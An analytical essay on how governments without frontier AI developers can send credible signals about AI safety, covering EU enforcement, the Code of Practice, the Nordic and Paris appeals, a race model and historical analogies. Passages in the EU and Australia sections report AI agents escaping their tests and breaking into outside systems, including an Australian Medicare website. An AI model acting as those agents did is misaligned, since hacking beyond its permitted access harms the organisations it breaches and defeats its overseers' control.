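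A European case against OpenAI could have several motives. The commissioners might fear losing control of AI, or they might have the more ordinary worry that escaped agents will hack European companies. They might want to give Mistral an advantage, or to show voters that Trump does not decide European law. A government that fears catastrophe could work on a treaty with an EU that fears losing control of AI, and perhaps with one that worries about hacking, but it would get little from an EU with either of the other motives.

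The stated American objection to AI rules is that they hold back innovation, an objection to international regulation that Virkkunen acknowledged in early October, Uuk reports. But Washington already treats the EU's other digital rules as discrimination against American companies, so it can easily see a case against two American AI developers the same way. The EU could reply that it is investigating these two because their agents broke into other organisations. No similar incident at Mistral is publicly known, so the EU has not yet had to show it would treat a European company the same way.

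Opinion in Washington will also soon be divided. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen hopes to raise global rules with the new Congress but does not expect quick results. A Democratic committee chair might accept the EU's safety argument even if the White House dismisses it as protectionism.

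The EU could reduce the ambiguity by stating its priorities. Yoder describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager in which talk alone can be informative when two governments bargain over several issues. A government that admits to caring less about one issue is less likely to get its way on it, which makes its claims about the others more believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, and this made its commitment to West Berlin more credible. If Virkkunen said that the EU would compromise on app stores but not on frontier AI, Washington could immediately demand that compromise. That risk would make the statement more credible, but the officials who enforce the app-store rules would strongly dislike it.

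Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese article about the EU's "conditional need" for Chinese models, describes European companies turning to those models because they are cheap and because Washington could cut off access to American ones. The article argues that the EU wants Chinese models as leverage against the United States but won't give up its regulatory sovereignty to get them, so it keeps its market open and requires developers to comply with its rules. One commentator doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but this one explains the EU's approach in terms of markets and power and gives little weight to fear of catastrophe.

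### What EU inspectors could tell a rival

Beijing might learn more from the EU about American developers than about the EU. Chinese researchers cannot inspect an American company's safety records or ask how often its agents have escaped. The AI Office can request this information, and sometimes access to the model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases. If so, the office could ask about systems that Beijing cannot test.

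The information the office gets still depends on the companies. As Martino Lena notes, the Code of Practice lets them decide which information is relevant, so a company can meet the requirements while disclosing little.

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act limit what the office can pass on. Officials must protect trade secrets, including source code, and information that affects public or national security. They must also delete data once they no longer need it. The EU can exchange confidential information with regulators in another country only if it has an agreement with them that guarantees adequate protection. It appears to have no such agreement with China on frontier AI, and the American government would object strongly to one.

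The rules allow public warnings, and the Commission would probably publish a final decision with the business secrets removed, as it does in competition cases. A Chinese official reading a decision about the Hugging Face breach might learn how many agents escaped, which precautions failed and what OpenAI changed. The decision would probably leave out how OpenAI protects its models' weights, because that would help anyone who wanted to steal them.

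Beijing would also have reasons to distrust the findings. Of the EU's 27 members, 23 belong to NATO, and the AI Office has few staff and depends heavily on what companies tell it. A suspicious official might expect it to be lenient with American developers. Suppose the official thinks a company's safeguards are 50% likely to be sound, and expects the office to approve 95% of sound companies and 60% of unsound ones. Of 100 sound and 100 unsound companies, the office would approve 95 and 60, so its approval would raise the official's estimate only from 50% to 61%. It would criticize 5 sound companies and 40 unsound ones, so criticism would lower the estimate to 11%. Under these assumptions, the office's criticism of American developers would alarm Beijing much more than its approval would reassure it.

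Washington has less need of European help with Chinese developers, because it can test their open models itself. But it would like to know how much computing power a Chinese lab used, and on which chips, to help with export controls. Chinese developers therefore have a particular reason to be careful with the AI Office, since they may suspect that anything they disclose will reach the Americans. Article 78 would allow such sharing only under a suitable agreement, but a promise of European confidentiality may do little to reassure a company that could lose its chip supply.

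### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers also send signals by deciding whether to sign the Code of Practice. The Commission wrote in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that by signing, companies "signal their intent" to follow the Code. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is about severe risks, and it matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

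On 1 August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies. Eight were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER), three were French (Mistral AI, LINAGORA and Pleias), three were Italian (Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb) and two were German (Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs). The other five were Cohere, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

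| Developer | Position | Likely cost of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | Low, since each already had a safety framework |
| Mistral | Signed all three chapters | Moderate, because it has fewer people to do the work |
| xAI | Signed only safety and security | Low for that chapter; higher for copyright and transparency |
| Meta | Refused | Low for safety; apparently higher for the rest |
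| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Not on the list | Possibly high, because of Chinese export and data rules |

Signing the EU's AI code of practice adds little to a company's legal duties, which apply whether or not it signs. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, which would appeal to careless and careful companies alike. The large American developers' signatures are therefore weak evidence that they take catastrophic risk seriously.

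xAI's partial signature is a little more informative. By accepting the safety chapter and rejecting the others, xAI showed that it objected mainly to the rules on copyright and disclosure. It must now show by other means that it complies with those rules. But xAI had already published a safety framework, so the chapter it accepted also required the least change.

Meta objected in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. But Huxiu lists Meta among roughly 190 signatories of a separate voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content. In September 2026, Meta and xAI also joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a White House safety pledge built around independent audits and internal controls, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Signing a pledge that is only morally binding carries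 little risk, and all six companies had something to gain from pleasing Trump. Meta's different answers suggest that it objects to making promises to a regulator that can fine it, which doesn't mean it is careless about safety.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code matters more now than it did in 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta considers its Muse Wonder model a match for ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office will have to judge one of the leading American developers without the Code as a common standard.

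Signing could create problems for Chinese developers. None of the companies behind the leading Chinese models signed the labelling code either, and Huxiu names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese company that did. The article suggests that Beijing may restrict exports of model weights sooner if the developers sign and promote their open models in Europe, but that if they stay out, the EU may examine them case by case and they lose influence over the rules. The safety and security chapter would probably cause more trouble than the labelling code, because it involves showing risk assessments to a foreign regulator, and Chinese law restricts what companies can give foreign enforcement authorities.

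DeepSeek would be unlikely to sign without at least tacit approval from Beijing, so a missing Chinese signature is poor evidence that a company is careless. For the same reason, Washington could learn more from a Chinese signature than from an American one, since it would be evidence about the Chinese government as well as the company.

### Companies and their governments

Evidence about a company usually reveals little about its government. If the AI Office found that OpenAI's safeguards were excellent, Beijing would have less reason to fear an accident at OpenAI, but just as much reason to fear that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's technology against China. A model that is safe in the sense that it reliably does what its operator wants could even make a better weapon.

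The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An inspector could therefore examine the model that OpenAI sells to European businesses without seeing a version adapted for the American armed forces. Patell and Guest cite American defence contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They add that the US government may become more closely involved with AI companies, and that adversaries may believe the links are close even when they are not.

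This belief complicates any attempt to reassure Beijing through inspections. If Chinese officials treat American companies as part of the American state, they might dismiss a company's good behaviour as staged by Washington, but take a breach by its agents as evidence of what Washington wants. Washington could make the same mistake about Chinese companies.

A company's conduct may also reflect its government's orders. Martino Lena mentions that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. The American administration had for a time asked developers not to share new models with the institute, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic was itself reluctant or was following that request.

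The home government's reaction to an inspection is better evidence. If Washington allowed European officials to work inside American laboratories and report on unreleased models, it would be accepting some risk to its secrets and some loss of freedom. A government planning a surprise with those models would want to avoid both. Even then, Beijing would learn only about the laboratories the inspectors could enter and the people currently in office.

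### The precedent of American bribery prosecutions

The EU might influence Washington without convincing it. The United States has influenced other countries in a similar way with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a 1977 law against bribing foreign officials. The law can apply to foreign companies with certain links to the United States, such as shares listed there. Washington Monthly's *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (2012) reported that only one of the ten largest settlements involved an American company, KBR. The others included Siemens and Daimler from Germany and Alcatel-Lucent from France. Together the ten companies had paid nearly $3.2 billion.

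Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, studied how these cases affected the companies' home countries. They tracked over time where American prosecutors had intervened and whether each country enforced its own law against foreign bribery. Countries where American prosecutors had intervened were twenty times more likely to enforce their own rules.

That effect is very large, though the prosecutors may not have caused all of it. They choose their cases, and may have favoured countries whose authorities were already willing to share evidence and perhaps about to act anyway. The general result is still believable, because a government may be embarrassed when foreigners punish its best-known companies, and might prefer to punish them itself and keep the fines.

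American motives were mixed too. Prosecuting foreign companies helped American ones, which had been losing contracts to competitors that could still pay bribes. Other countries began enforcing their own bribery laws anyway, so this kind of influence can work even if nobody believes the regulator is sincere.

The parallel with AI is weaker in several ways. By the time of the large American cases, the main industrial countries had signed a 1997 convention against foreign bribery, organised by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most had suitable laws but were not enforcing them, and they had little reason to object when the United States punished conduct they had agreed to ban. No such treaty exists for frontier AI, and the United States has no federal law on it that prosecutors could be embarrassed into enforcing.

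The United States was also much more powerful than most of the countries whose companies it prosecuted, and had restricted its own companies for twenty years before the convention. Its negotiators were asking other governments to impose restrictions that American exporters already faced. The EU has less power over Washington than Washington had over Germany or France, and it has hardly any frontier developers of its own to restrict first.

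The closest parallel may be in the US states. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, and their officials might not want Brussels to be the only authority acting against companies such as OpenAI. If the Commission opened a case and California followed with its own, the EU would have achieved roughly what American prosecutors did, even if the White House still saw the EU's action as protectionism.

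## What else can states without frontier developers do that rivals would believe?

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for tighter control of frontier AI. Neither country has a frontier developer, so they were mostly addressing companies and governments elsewhere. The text, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

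1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

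Leaders from 20 countries signed at launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. In the announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb and Støre encouraged others to join. A day later, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries. One more may have signed, or Stanciuc may have counted differently.

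The United States and China did not sign the appeal. Neither did India, Japan, South Korea, Britain or France, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which cautions that not signing is different from opposing the appeal. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Andy Burnham was under pressure at home to add Britain's name but was planning a G20 agreement instead. Neither Britain nor France seems to have signed since.

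The leaders gave up almost nothing by signing. The appeal has no deadline or budget and binds nobody. The signatories did take a position that the White House disliked, since Donald Trump told the General Assembly that week that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But 22 people shared the risk of displeasing the White House, and none of their countries appears to have suffered for it.

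Prime Minister Støre had already described the problem in stronger terms, telling a news agency that the state would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). This was easy to say, even if he meant it, because Norway has no frontier developer to regulate.

### The Paris declaration

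Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron hosted talks that produced a second text, and this time companies signed it too. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. EU law barely covers that stage of development. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

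The Dutch government lists nine countries (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories of the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and it sets no shared limit on acceptable risk.

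France and Britain signed this text after staying out of the September call, possibly because it is softer. The September signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, whereas in Paris developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". France has Mistral to protect, and Britain depends on developers' goodwill for its testing. France also hosted the Paris talks and would have found it hard to refuse to sign.

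Germany fought binding rules for foundation models in 2023, when Aleph Alpha was lobbying its ministers, but it signed the September call. The escaped agents of summer 2026 may have changed the government's mind. Germany's hopes of a national frontier company had also faded by then, so a suspicious observer would point out that it had less to lose by signing.

Companies' support makes the Paris declaration more useful in practice, because they would have to build the shutdown mechanisms. But since OpenAI also signed it, a minister does not risk a dispute with the company by signing.

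### What followers gain when leaders slow down

The strongest reason to doubt appeals like these is that countries behind in AI gain ground if the leaders slow down, so they might ask for restraint even if they don't fear a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model that helps show how large this gain could be.

The model has two states, a leader and a follower, each of which can race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all economically useful work) or pause to make it as safe as possible. Pausing slows a state down but does not take it out of the contest. If a state that raced wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, which harms both countries. A safe win is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and C is the cost of losing control.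 Given that its rival pauses, a state should pause too if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B measures how much speed a racing state gains over a pausing one. If the rival races, a state should pause only if

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

One of the paper's settings has a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, which makes B 1.5. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both act alike, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

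| State | Pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is at least | Pauses while its rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Follower | 2.8 | 13.4 |

The follower has to fear a loss of control about seven times as much as the leader before it will join a pause. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it gains less from cutting corners. A follower can gain by asking for a pause and then ignoring it, because its chance of winning rises from 27% to 62% if the leader pauses while it races.

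Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but this result does little to help that campaign. The model also leaves out a great deal. It treats the contest as a single decision and assumes a catastrophe would harm both states equally. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

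A rival should therefore check whether a government calling for restraint would accept the same limits on its own laboratories. On 2 December, just over three weeks after the Paris declaration, the French presidency announced a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). This makes France look more like the follower in the model than a worried bystander. Wanting both safety and a place in the race is not necessarily hypocritical, since Anthropic says much the same about itself.

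Moldova and Kenya, which signed the September call, are not in the race at all, and the model does not cover states like them. Suppose such a state gets what the loser gets: 1 − W if the winner keeps control, and a loss of C if not. If the leading states pause instead of racing, its expected gain is

0.15 × (1 − W + C)

With W = 0.7, a state that has no fear of catastrophe (C = 0) gains 0.045 from a pause, because a failed project would deprive it of the benefits that spill over from a successful one. A state with C = 3 gains 0.495. Both would sign an appeal that required no sacrifice, but the second state would accept a loss up to eleven times as large to get a pause. An act that lost it 0.2 would therefore meet the condition for a credible signal, provided that the act made a pause more likely and brought the state no other benefit.

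### Australia and the Medicare breach

Supporters of these appeals can reply that countries without frontier developers have good reason to be afraid, because they bear the risks without controlling them. On 18 July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The site held aggregate figures on health spending, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

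Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about how long the company took to disclose it. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts between officials that show delays and worry in Canberra.

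The breach seems to have done little harm, but it put Australia in an uncomfortable position. The company was in California, and the Australian government had not been watching its tests and learned of the breach late. Albanese signed the September call two days before he made the breach public, so the appeal for shared incident reports may have come from experience.

All this makes Australian concern easier to believe, though mostly because of what happened to Australia rather than how it responded. Suppose an official in Beijing reads about Medicare and raises their estimate of the chance that Australia is sincere from 40% to 60%. If 90% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would sign an appeal, Australia's signature then raises the estimate only to 63%. The rebuke to OpenAI also adds little, because criticizing a foreign company after a hack is popular with voters whether or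 not a prime minister worries about catastrophe.

A government that wanted only to protect its websites would ask for faster incident reports and better-secured tests. It would have much less reason to want an institution that convenes states when models cross capability thresholds. Support for such an institution is therefore slightly better evidence that a government's concern extends beyond its websites, if it still presses for the institution after news coverage fades.

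### The nuclear ban treaty

States without a dangerous technology have tried to restrain its owners before. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids members to possess nuclear weapons, allow them on their territory, or help or encourage anyone else to have them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations.

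The treaty changed very little for most of the countries that joined. They had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and many in Latin America, Africa and the Pacific belonged to nuclear-free zones. Costa Rica and Fiji gave up no protection by joining. Their governments may well have cared deeply about nuclear war, but joining did not show that they did.

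America's allies had much more to lose by joining, because a member of the treaty cannot easily ask another country to threaten nuclear war on its behalf. In October 2016 the United States urged the other NATO members to vote against starting negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO country to attend the negotiations, after pressure from its parliament, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. No NATO member has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia. Sweden, which was then outside NATO, voted for the treaty. The American defence secretary reportedly warned Sweden that signing would damage military cooperation, and in 2019 Sweden announced that it would not sign.

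The few exceptions include the Philippines, which joined despite its defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan, which joined despite its alliance with Russia. These two memberships are more informative than most of the others, though neither country relied on a nuclear guarantee as openly as Germany or Japan does. The Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, which suggests why the country might have been willing to give up more to join.

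An observer could therefore learn most from the countries that would lose something by joining. If Norway had joined and accepted a breach with NATO, its opposition to nuclear weapons would have been hard to dismiss as posturing. Its refusal is much weaker evidence that it doesn't oppose them, because many governments that fear nuclear war also believe American weapons help prevent it, and so had a sincere reason to stay out.

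New Zealand, which has no nuclear weapons, did accept such a loss long before the treaty existed. In 1985 it turned away an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, and the following year the United States suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand. The government could have ended the dispute by letting the ships back in, but in 1987 it put the ban into law, and successive governments have kept it. By keeping the ban, New Zealand gave up a defence guarantee that its neighbour Australia took care to keep.

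Of the 20 countries behind the September call, 11 are in NATO and another is Australia. None of these 12 has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so they seem willing to sign appeals that mildly upset the United States, but not treaties that might lose them its protection. The AI equivalent would be a treaty whose members risked losing access to American models, which would be a plausible threat after the American export directive of June 2026.

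### Dutch export controls

The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but it has ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. It withheld the export licence in 2019, under American pressure. From September 2023 it also required export licences for the more advanced models of an older type of machine, and it widened that requirement a year later.

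These controls cost money, first for ASML, its shareholders and its suppliers, and then for the Dutch treasury. In January 2024 ASML expected the latest restrictions to affect 10 to 15% of its Chinese sales, a loss of roughly €0.7 to €1.1 billion a year based on 2023 sales of about €7 billion. Its total Chinese sales still rose to about €10 billion in 2024, because Chinese chipmakers bought so many of the machines they could still get. ASML probably loses more on its extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost well over €100 million each and which China has never been able to buy. The Netherlands also risks Chinese retaliation against its other exporters.

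A Dutch government with no fear of AI catastrophe would still have had good reasons to accept these losses. The United States is the main guarantor of Dutch security and badly wanted the controls. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the US government might have restricted them anyway. In explaining the 2023 rules, the Dutch government mentioned military uses of advanced chips, unwanted strategic dependence and the Netherlands' technological lead.

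Above all, the controls depend on where the buyer is, not on how carefully anyone uses the chips. ASML can sell its best machines to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips that American developers use to train frontier models. The controls do nothing to slow those developers, even if their agents are the ones that escape. Beijing presumably already knew that the Netherlands is a loyal American ally, and it can fairly take the controls as further evidence of that.

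The same machines could support a much better signal. Suppose the Dutch government licensed them only to chipmakers whose customers, in any country, reported their large training runs to an international inspectorate. ASML might lose sales in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and the US government would be furious. A government that only wanted to please the Americans would never do this, but even a sincere one might refuse, because the policy could destroy ASML, the country's most valuable company, if competitors eventually replaced it, and the Netherlands might have to back down within weeks. But even a much smaller step, such as asking ASML's customers outside China for some information about end use, would be better evidence of concern about safety than another restriction on China.

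### Markets open only to certified countries

Countries with less unusual industries could make access to their markets depend on AI safety standards. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify countries whose governments enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. Because the organisation would certify countries rather than companies, these restrictions would affect even careful developers in uncertified countries. International bodies for aviation and shipping already check governments' oversight in a similar way.

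If Kenya joined and the United States remained uncertified, Kenyans would be harmed first. A bank in Nairobi might lose the American model behind its customer service, and importers would have to find out whether anyone had used such a model to design a machine or write its software. Kenyan exporters would also suffer if Washington retaliated. Losing one small market would barely affect American developers. They would feel the loss if the EU, Canada and Australia were members, though the EU's market alone is probably too small to make leading companies give up a valuable capability.

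An insincere state could support certification when most uncertified goods competed with its own, and then ask for exemptions for everything it needed. It could also join early if the import ban applied only once enough other countries had joined, since it would give up nothing until then. The Paris signatories could set up an organisation on those terms now, but doing so would reveal little about their motives.

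Members would send a believable signal by closing their markets to a product they wanted and could not replace. A government that excluded an American coding agent, even though no certified country made one as good, would be accepting slower software development and angry businesses. The signal would be even more convincing if the same government accepted a ruling against itself. Finland, for example, might lose certification because it had too few inspectors, and have to stop exporting AI products until it hired more.

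Certification would also make it easier for outsiders to tell safety measures from protectionism. Inspectors would apply published standards to every country, so a government that ignored their findings to favour an ally would do so publicly. But if most members have no frontier developers, they can write standards that only other countries will struggle to meet.

### Refusing to buy or host

Without setting up a new organisation, a state could bar its ministries, hospitals and armed forces from using any model whose developer refuses independent testing or fails to report serious incidents. This would hurt taxpayers and public employees, who would have to do without some of the best tools, and perhaps national security, if those tools can find flaws in government software. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), countries that limit their use of foreign frontier AI risk falling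 irreversibly behind economically and militarily.

In February 2025 Australia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices, citing security. The ban required little sacrifice, because officials had American alternatives and Australia's main ally approved. Banning OpenAI's products after the Medicare breach would have inconvenienced officials and risked friction with that ally, and Australia seems not to have done it. Observers could have learned more about how seriously Australia took the breach from its next software contract than from the speech at the UN.

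Insincere governments can also refuse to buy. One might cite safety when it rejects American models but really want its ministries to buy from a national company, or it might announce a boycott of a system it never planned to use. A rival can check whether the government applies the same safety test to domestic suppliers, and whether it keeps the boycott when a much better model comes out.

A state can also lose investment by refusing to host data centres. Developers need land, electricity and planning permission to build them, and countries with cheap power compete to offer these. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to build a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as one of the first customers. If the Emirati government offered that capacity only for models that had passed the mandatory tests in the September call, which its foreign minister signed, it would risk billions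 in investment and its access to American chips. A government that cared only about money and influence would not take that risk and would accept every tenant it could get.

A refusal might achieve little if the developer moved to Texas, and a sincere government could reasonably decide that it was not worth the lost investment. In that case, conditions would work better than a ban. Norway or Finland could let developers use their electricity on condition that inspectors could watch large training runs and stop them in an emergency. Developers short of power might accept, and the host would lose only those that did not. The host would still risk losing investment to a neighbour that set fewer conditions.

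The Uppsala memo also suggests that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build frontier models together. At first this would make their appeals for restraint less believable, because they would have joined the race as followers. But with their own laboratory, they could later make the kind of sacrifice that Norway and Finland cannot make today, by delaying their best model because it failed a safety test while American and Chinese companies kept releasing theirs.
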